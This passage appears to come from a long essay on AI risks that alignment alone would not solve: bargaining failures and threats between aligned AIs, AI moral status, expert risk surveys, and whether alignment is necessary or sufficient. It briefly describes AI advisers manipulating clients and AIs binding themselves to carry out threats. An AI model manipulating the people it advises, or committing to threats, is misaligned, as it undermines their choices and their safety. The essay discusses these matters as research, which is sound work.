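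Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that he thought both problems were real and that people working on AI safety were neglecting them, but he disagreed about the solutions. Wei Dai had suggested that AI could learn its goals from idealised people, who would think about moral questions in safe and familiar surroundings with all their needs met. In many cases Shah would rather trust real people who had to live with the result. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that was better than humanity at philosophy and got it right on the first try, since people had struggled with the subject for thousands of years. He hoped instead to train the people who supervise AI to be more cautious and humble.

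This might work for a few hundred supervisors at an AI company, but it would do little for millions of customers, who are the people most likely to ask an AI what to think or to receive messages from somebody else's AI.

Shah saw the second problem as one example of a broader danger, that competing superintelligent systems could do bad things even if each was aligned. He preferred to avoid that situation, but admitted that this seemed very hard and that he had no great answer for what to do if it happened. Wei Dai accepted that AI systems might avoid conflict by merging in a way that each could verify. But the terms of a merger would reflect how much power each side had beforehand, and people with complicated or uncertain values might already have lost some of theirs.

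### Threats and failed bargains between aligned AIs

Clifton's agenda is about what he calls cooperation failures, in which powerful actors with AI destroy value that they could have shared. These include wars, threats, and situations where everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. The AI systems involved may be aligned with their operators or misaligned, and some failures could occur between people who use AI only as a tool. Clifton expected the losses to grow with the actors' power.

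He started from a puzzle about war. Fighting is expensive, so two sides that know this should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. One explanation for why they fight anyway is that they can't divide what they want, but this is a weak explanation, because they could let a simulation they both trust decide who gets it. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. On average, the first country would gain 40 from a war and the second would gain 20. If the simulation decided instead, with the same 60 per cent chance for the first country, they could expect 60 and 40.

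That leaves two better explanations. One is that a side may be unable to promise convincingly to keep a deal, as in the earlier example of the rising country. The other is that each side has secrets about its own strength. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side, and a side that is secretly strong expects a 70 per cent chance of victory. That side will refuse anything less than 60. If both are strong, a settlement needs 120, more than the 100 available. If war did 20 worth of damage to each side, both would accept 50. Clifton cites a model with the same result: a settlement that is sure to keep the peace exists only if war is damaging enough.

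Each side could reveal its strength, but a weak side has a reason to lie, so a strong side may not be believed. Aligned AI could even make this harder if it kept its owner's secrets better than human officials do.

Threats are the most distinctive part of the agenda. In one of Clifton's examples, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A sensible target should refuse, because the threatener would then only make itself worse off by carrying out the threat. But an AI might be able to rewrite its own code so that it has to carry out its threats, and prove this to others. The target could likewise bind itself never to give in. If both do this without knowing what the other has done, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

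This gives each side a reason to commit first. Clifton compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. In his version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, a driver who goes straight alone gains 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. In one equilibrium of this game, each driver goes straight 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in 1 per cent of games, which would be far too often if the drivers were two states with AI-controlled arsenals.

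Clifton describes a few ways to make such disasters less likely. For example, an AI could commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side refuses a fair division, so two AIs with the same idea of fairness would never fight. This could still fail if the AIs had different ideas of fairness or estimated the stakes slightly differently.

AI systems might also read each other's code, which people can't do with each other's minds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. Both then cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. But transparency can also help someone make threats, because committing yourself to a threat is of little use unless the other side can see that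 you can't back out.

A third proposal, which Clifton takes from Tobias Baumann, is the surrogate goal. For example, a government's AI might convincingly care as much about a worthless statue as about a power station. A blackmailer who finds the statue slightly easier to attack will threaten it instead, and if the talks fail, the government loses nothing it values. But the AI must be as willing to pay to protect the statue as it was to protect the power station, or the blackmailer will go back to the original threat. It is hard to see how the AI could prove that it is. It might also adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, and end up paying more each time.

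Christiano's confidence that aligned AIs could negotiate for their users applies here too, since none of these disasters benefits anyone. Clifton did not think peaceful bargaining would happen by default. People may keep control of the negotiations, and they often reject unfair offers even when accepting would leave them richer. Rational negotiators can also fail if several settlements are acceptable and each side insists on a different one. These are good reasons to study the problem, but almost all the evidence comes from invented payoffs, experiments with people and the history of war, so we can't tell from it how often aligned AIs would fail to agree.

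Clifton warned that the research could do harm, because a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective. He also wrote that the danger of conflict seems at first sight to be a reason to prefer one dominant actor, but he thought the full answer was probably more complicated.

Conflict between AIs was becoming less neglected by the end of 2020. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Edward Hughes and six colleagues, called for a field of research on giving machines the ability to cooperate and to help people cooperate. In its summary of the paper, Dafoe's centre, GovAI, credits it with inspiring the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

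### Would the AI itself matter?

All the problems so far concern harm to people. If some AI systems could suffer, or had other interests that mattered for their own sake, people could also wrong them. Alignment would not prevent this, since it makes an AI serve its operator without giving the operator any obligation to the AI. It might even hide the problem, because a company could train a suffering system to say that it was content.

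AI suffering could be a very serious problem because of the number of systems involved. A company that ran a million copies of a mind capable of suffering might do more harm in an afternoon than a cruel person could in a lifetime. If the systems could not feel anything, running them would do no harm beyond that of the electricity used.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" includes "mind crime prevention" among its criteria for good policy. This means governing AI so that nobody mistreats digital minds that have moral status. Another criterion concerns how many such minds people should create, which is related to their worry about copies outvoting the human electorate. Dafoe's agenda lists eleven criteria from the same work, such as AI safety, universal benefit and wisdom, but leaves out these two.

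Carl Shulman and Bostrom went into more detail in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which they drafted in 2020. Digital minds might be able to get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Ignoring their interests could then be an enormous wrong, but giving every interest equal weight might leave very little for humans. Shulman and Bostrom looked for arrangements under which both humans and digital minds could do well.

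The moral status of AI belongs with the other leftover problems because who may create beings with moral status, and what they are owed, are political questions as well as scientific ones. People concerned with AI governance seldom discussed it in that context. A different view is that solving alignment would also solve this problem, because an AI that wants only to help would be happy in its work. That may be true, but nobody knew how to check whether a machine was happy, or could be happy at all. Some people would also object to designing a being with moral status to enjoy servitude.

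### Why these problems and not others?

Dafoe wrote in 2020 that people worried about existential risk often concentrate on superintelligence, "probably because it most describes novel, concrete, and causally proximate ways" for humanity to lose all power. A machine that disobeys is easier to picture than many small changes in what people want. It is also harder to say who should have prevented those changes.

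The audience also affected which problems got attention. Dafoe's readers already cared about extreme stakes, which war, totalitarianism and unsafe AI races obviously have. Readers have to accept a longer argument before they worry about surrogate goals or the welfare of software.

Wei Dai asked why almost nobody else had publicised the comparison between human values and faulty software. His earlier attempts to discuss it had mostly met with silence. Shah said it felt harder to publish papers on the topic, and that he had been too focused on narrow technical problems, though he was new to the field. He also pointed out that silence online often means agreement, because people who agree with a post usually say nothing. Many researchers hoped to make AI safer step by step as it became more capable, which let them leave this problem for later.

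In 2011, Critch believed that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would take off and make a lot of alignment work necessary, but AI researchers said it was too soon to think about that. By 2020, he thought many alignment researchers were saying the same about the problems that would come after alignment.

Academic habits may explain some of the remaining neglect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that most social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, although many study how war and segregation can arise without anyone wanting them. Dafoe expected questions to be neglected if they brought no one direct profit or power and fell outside the traditional research fields. AI moral status fits this description well, since a company would probably lose money if it discovered that its product could suffer.

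There is less evidence that funders decided what people worked on. GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council for their support in its 2020 annual report, but this doesn't show that any of them chose the topics. The field's small size is a simpler explanation. GovAI, one of the main centres, had a core team of nine researchers that year and said its work covered only a small fraction of the problems.

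### What later lists added

An EA Forum post, *What we're missing*, argued that people were still neglecting structural risks even though AI governance had made promising progress on misalignment and misuse. But the neglected problems gradually got names and lists of projects.

In 2024 Lukas Finnveden, who later co-wrote the work on AI-enabled coups, published a long list of projects, other than alignment work, for making advanced AI go well. Digital minds had their own category, which covered their possible sentience and their rights. Another category was cooperation between AI systems. A third, which he called epistemics, was about using AI to help people reason well and preventing it from misleading them, so it covers much of what had worried Wei Dai. Finnveden also suggested preparing for alignment to fail, for example by trying to make a misaligned AI less likely to carry out threats.

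In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cover a wider range of problems. They argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and that misaligned AI is only one of the challenges this would create. Like Dafoe, they list concentrated power, new weapons and competitive pressure. They also include digital minds, damage to people's ability to reason together, the danger that one set of values becomes permanent, and the question of who may claim resources in space. Hardly anyone had treated that last question as an AI problem. If AI made it cheap to build industry beyond the Earth, whoever moved first might gain a permanent lead.

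A problem's place on a list is weak evidence that it got attention, because the list doesn't show how many people are working on it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also argued against waiting for aligned AI to solve these problems. They agreed that it could help with many of them, but thought that some would arrive before AI was capable enough to help, and that others would be easier to settle early. Like the Windfall Clause, an agreement to share outer space may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will win.

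## How well did the arguments show that alignment is necessary but not sufficient?

One reader of Critch's 2020 essay commented that solutions to alignment appear to be necessary, but not sufficient, for keeping humanity safe from AI. Many people would accept that sentence while disagreeing about almost everything else, because "not sufficient" can mean any of these, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

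1. Some bad outcome is possible even with aligned AI.
2. A large share of the expected loss from advanced AI would remain. (The expected loss counts each bad outcome by how bad it is and how likely it is.)
3. The remaining problems need work before anyone solves alignment.
4. Alignment work alone can add to the danger.

Carlsmith's dictator is enough to prove that a bad outcome is possible even with aligned AI, because even an unlikely counterexample refutes a guarantee. If "bad" means extinction, a war of conquest isn't a counterexample, but the doomsday cult whose AI obeys it is. The Production Web is a weaker counterexample, since Critch was eventually willing to call its companies misaligned. If "alignment" has its broad meaning, the dictator doesn't count as a counterexample.

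The dictator example proves that alignment isn't sufficient, but it proves none of the other three claims. It doesn't show how likely such problems are, or whether work on them can wait until alignment is solved.

### How much of the danger would be left?

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that developers align powerful AI, a 0.7 chance of a good outcome if they do, and no chance of one if they don't. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Misaligned AI accounts for 0.20 of the 0.44 chance of a bad outcome, and problems that remain after alignment account for the other 0.24, slightly more than half.

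The dictator is still possible if the two figures are changed to 0.6 and 0.95. The total is then 0.57, almost the same as before, but the problems that remain after alignment account for only 0.03 of the 0.43 chance of a bad outcome, or 7 per cent.

With the original figures, adding 0.1 to the chance of alignment raises the total to 0.63, while adding 0.1 to the chance of a good outcome given alignment raises it to 0.64. This assumes that work on one probability doesn't affect the other. The difference is tiny, and it isn't enough to decide what to work on, because the calculation leaves out how much work each improvement takes. If ten researchers could add 0.1 to the chance of alignment, and the other improvement would take a hundred, alignment would be a much better use of researchers' time.

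Nobody has measured either probability, so the available evidence is informed people's guesses. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest risk was unaligned AI, at about 1 in 10, and the next largest he could name was engineered pandemics, at about 1 in 30. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

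Ord gave no separate figure for the danger of people using aligned AI badly. Some of it would fall under engineered pandemics, if AI helped make the disease, and some under his entries for unforeseen or other human-made risks. But subtracting his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves only about 1 in 15 for everything else, including nuclear war and asteroids. So on his figures, misalignment is most of the danger from AI.

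He also estimated that ruling out war between great powers would remove roughly a tenth of all existential risk, or more than one percentage point. Part of that reduction would presumably come from safer AI development, because countries that don't expect to fight each other have less reason to hurry. Reducing a problem that alignment wouldn't solve can therefore also reduce the risk of misalignment, so no estimate can fully separate the two risks.

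Critch disagreed with Ord about where most of the danger was. In a reply to Christiano, he said that a plurality of his probability of existential failure, which could be less than half, came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. But he told Kosoy that processes like the Production Web accounted for most of the probability he gave to extinction from transformative AI. He didn't say how large the total was.

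### What the surveys found

The best evidence from the period is a survey of researchers in August 2020, three months before Critch's essay. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 people, mostly at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the cause:

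- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- People fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without advances in AI.
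- Somebody deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for an additional "other" option. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50 per cent in total. This suggests that typical researchers in the field attribute about half the risk to something other than the three best-known misalignment scenarios.

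But half is probably too high for the problems that would remain after alignment, because at least a few of the "other" scenarios that people described were variations on misalignment. The medians for war and misuse alone add up to 20–25 per cent. There was no separate option for a permanent dictatorship or anything like the Production Web, so people may have counted those under misuse or "other".

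The respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty). Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios might overlap, and advised readers to treat the results only as a rough guide.

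Their question was also slightly different, because they asked what had caused a catastrophe, not what would happen if alignment were solved. A world that avoids a misaligned AI in 2040 can still have a catastrophic war in 2050, so removing half the causes need not remove half the risk.

Later estimates have similar problems. Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). His estimate combined failures of the model itself with failures of people, organisations and states, without a separate figure for either. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but that figure doesn't separate the causes either. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders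 on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who find the danger remote are unlikely to become AI safety leaders or attend a summit on existential security.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest recent estimate by type of risk. In late 2025, 272 experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as they were, and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

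| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentrated power and unfair distribution | 18% | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

Misalignment doesn't stand out in these results, which is some support for the view that other problems matter as much. But a "catastrophe" here could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, all far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that in forecasting tournaments where a catastrophe required 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The categories also overlap, because "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned systems. Finally, the experts rated only the risks they knew about.

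*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much more pessimistic about alignment. It treats loss of control as the default outcome if people build superintelligence soon, and lists misuse and war as separate dangers. Suppose this is right, the chance of solving alignment is only 0.1, and the chance of a good outcome if it is solved is one half. Misalignment then accounts for 0.90 of the 0.95 chance of a bad outcome, and the remaining problems account for 0.05. But those problems would still ruin half of the futures in which alignment worked. A pessimist about alignment can therefore think both that the remaining problems are a small part of today's danger and that solving alignment would leave the world in serious trouble.

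Much of the disagreement depends on how AI develops. If one system pulls far ahead of all others within weeks, the result depends almost entirely on whether that system is aligned and who controls it. If many systems improve side by side, existing companies, armies and laws influence the result more. Dafoe made this point in 2020, and argued that people who expect the second kind of future should work on a much wider range of problems. The guesses are good evidence that well-informed people took the remaining problems seriously, but we can't tell from them whether those problems make up a tenth of the danger or most of it.

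### Could the rest wait for aligned AI?

The best objection to working on the remaining problems early is that aligned AI will help solve them. Critch considered one version, in which somebody uses aligned AI to govern other powerful technologies. He thought this amounted to taking over the world in the name of safety. Christiano also opposed such plans, but pointed out that aligned AI might instead help people negotiate and draft agreements.

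Two governments that both want to avoid a war, for example, could have their AI systems search thousands of possible treaties for one that each side could verify. Another reader of the essay imagined an AI that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. An AI that doesn't reliably do what people want would be a poor choice for either job, so it may make sense to work on alignment first.

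If this is right, the two probabilities are not independent. Suppose the extra alignment work raises the chance of alignment by 0.1, to 0.9, and the better helpers that result raise the chance of a good outcome afterwards by 0.05, to 0.75. The total chance is then 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, compared with 0.64 from working on the leftover problems directly. The leftover problems would be as real as before, but alignment would be the better thing to work on.

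Critch called leaving questions of social choice to future AI "a terrible idea", because people would become less able to check whether its answers were reasonable. Suppose a country asks an AI how to combine its citizens' wishes about sharing the profits from AI. Every voting rule has some defect, so somebody must decide which to accept. An aligned AI can explain the defects honestly, but a government that has never studied the subject might not notice if the AI left one out by mistake.

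Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, partly answers this. Drexler expected people to be able to run many different AI systems and have them compete with and criticise one another. The government could ask a second system, built separately, to look for errors in the first one's advice.

Drexler also argued that an AI adviser trained to get results may learn to manipulate its client into choosing whatever it recommends, whereas one that only sets out several options, with the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each, has no need to. But he admitted that competition might favour systems whose messages people like to hear. Critch's objection is therefore a good reason for some people to study these questions in advance, but it doesn't show that AI would be of little help.

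A more serious problem is that the people in control may not ask for help. The directors of a company that has just built the first aligned AGI could ask it how to put it under the control of a more legitimate body, but they got their jobs by pursuing the company's aims and may prefer to keep control themselves. If they do ask, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of a plan that comes from the company and its own AI. Meanwhile, a rival may be only a few months behind, and the company's government may be considering seizing the system. If the company uses its AI to hold them both off, it is already exercising the kind of power that the plan was supposed to restrain.

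The objection is strong when a problem hurts everyone and they would all welcome a solution, as with the farmers who pump too much water. It is weak when whoever controls the AI benefits from the problem. The clearest example is a government or company that abuses its power, and another is a winner that refuses to share its profits.

Racing is a special case because an agreement not to race might have to be ready at about the same time as the alignment method. The method might work only up to some level of capability, beyond which nobody can vouch for it. Competitors would then have a commercial reason to push their systems past that level as soon as they had the method.

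Some problems therefore need work before alignment is solved, but that work needn't produce a finished plan. Dafoe compared the international control of AI with that of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, misunderstandings and the personalities of a few officials, which nobody could have planned for decades earlier.

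Dafoe thought a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years in advance, was almost certain to fail. He guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its findings, such as having experts whom governments know and trust when a crisis comes.

Some of the work doesn't require research. A commenter on Critch's essay had worked for a medical equipment company, where a regulator could inspect records of every step in development and keep a product off the market. He saw no technical obstacle to regulating powerful AI in the same way. This supports starting early, because passing such a law takes years, but it counts against Critch's view that technical research on accountability has to come first.

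### Could alignment work make things worse?

Critch makes the clearest argument that alignment work can do harm, which is that it leaves less time to prepare for powerful systems. The dictator's obedient army and the engineer's secret loyalty are two more examples of how it can do harm.

These examples show that alignment work can add to particular dangers. It would be harmful overall only if it lowered the chance of a good outcome given alignment by enough to outweigh the increase in the chance of alignment. In the example where the chance of alignment is 0.8 and the chance of a good outcome given alignment is 0.7, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.56. If alignment work raised the 0.8 to 0.9, it would do net harm only if it also lowered the 0.7 to below about 0.62, since 0.9 × 0.62 is about 0.56.

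If each year of preparation adds 0.02 to the chance of a good outcome given alignment, the work would have to bring powerful AI forward by about four years to cancel its benefit. That is conceivable, but Critch didn't estimate how much sooner AI would arrive or how much people would have achieved in the lost time.

Some alignment methods would also help governments directly. Shah observed that most demands on AI companies will be for systems that satisfy some vague property, such as being fair. If a law forbids chatbots to deceive people into thinking they are human, engineers have to turn "deceive" into something a system can learn from, then make sure the system behaves the same way in situations they didn't test. These are the subjects of preference learning and robustness, the two areas that Critch rated least helpful to human survival. Critch thought companies would do this work anyway.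 Shah thought they might agree about that and differ mainly because he was much more optimistic that ordinary governance could handle the risks.

The calculations so far treat every bad outcome as equally bad, but Kosoy could imagine a tyranny with obedient machines that was worse than extinction. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a failure after alignment is worth −x on average. Alignment is then worth having if 0.7 is more than 0.3x, so x must be less than about 2.3. Many of these failures, such as a very unequal distribution of wealth, would be much better than extinction, so an average as low as −2.3 would require a large share of horrific ones.

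Someone who thinks a good outcome is unlikely even after alignment would need a much less extreme assumption. If the chance of a good outcome were 0.3 instead of 0.7, alignment would stop being worth having once x reached about 0.43. Alignment work could therefore do harm overall, but these arguments come nowhere near proving it.

### Is alignment necessary?

People sometimes confuse the claim that AI must be aligned for things to go well with the claim that more people must work on aligning it. Shah put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10 per cent if nobody worked on it out of concern for the long-term future. On that estimate, alignment might well be necessary, but ordinary commercial work would probably achieve it.

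The most obvious way to avoid needing alignment is not to build the systems that require it. The world would lose whatever those systems could have done to advance medicine or reduce poverty, but it might still do well by other means. But everyone able to build them would have to keep from doing so, even as the technology became cheaper. That would require the kind of agreement that competing companies and states have found hard to reach.

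Drexler described a less drastic alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence, in which a single agent pursues its own goals across the whole world. He observed that companies mostly develop AI to provide services, such as translation, and that a service does a bounded task and then stops. A translation system might have more knowledge of history and chemistry than any human and still use it only to translate. Other services would design and test new ones. Together, these services could eventually do everything a general agent could, with no single system in charge.

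He also thought people would have little reason to let AI make their most important decisions. A car has to react quickly to avoid a pedestrian, but the quality of a strategy matters more than how fast it is chosen. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options, and a general or chief executive would probably want to keep the final say.

One reader objected that a person who simply wants more money would find an agent that earns it without supervision extremely valuable, even if the wider economy doesn't need such agents. Drexler conceded that systems built to maximise money would be a particularly difficult problem, and that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents, but he argued that a prepared world might survive them. Before such agents existed, people would use AI to simulate attacks and design defences, giving the attackers every benefit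 of the doubt. They would then install the defences with plenty of resources to spare, and monitor what potentially hostile agents could physically do. Drexler stressed that this plan did not depend on anyone having aligned a general agent.

This is a real but limited challenge to the claim that alignment is necessary. The defences and the systems that design them must do what their operators want, so they need to be aligned in the sense that Leike and colleagues used. Drexler argues that aligning many bounded services may be enough, and should be easier than aligning one agent that is free to act throughout the world. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his general model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from what he had expected. Today's models provide services, as he predicted, but a single model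 can both translate a letter and break into a network by itself, which makes it harder to restrict each system to one narrow task.

If Drexler is right, unaligned agents would not guarantee a bad outcome, so alignment would be very useful but not strictly necessary. Suppose the chance of a good outcome without alignment is 0.2 instead of zero. The overall chance of a good outcome in the original example then rises from 0.56 to 0.60, and adding 0.1 to the chance of alignment raises it by 0.05 instead of 0.07.

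Drexler's proposal also depends heavily on solving the problems that would remain after alignment. He wrote that his work made the question of what AI might choose to do look relatively tractable, and drew attention to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". He expected AI services to help criminals, threaten people's jobs and privacy, and make products that please people while harming them. People would also have to run the surveillance and the defences, and they could abuse them.

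Dafoe claimed that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient, which would make alignment secondary in a different way. This claim is compatible with the view that AI must be aligned, since good institutions could ensure that it is. But Dafoe allowed for an exception, writing that without such institutions perhaps nothing short of a "technical miracle" would be enough. That miracle would have to be more than intent alignment, since an AI that does what its operator wants doesn't protect others from the operator.

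It is harder to test whether the right institutions would be sufficient. If "right" means whichever institutions would prevent all four of Dafoe's catastrophes, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to build. To make the claim testable, somebody would have to describe particular institutions in advance and show that they could get safety research done in time, stop a race and restrain the people who run them.
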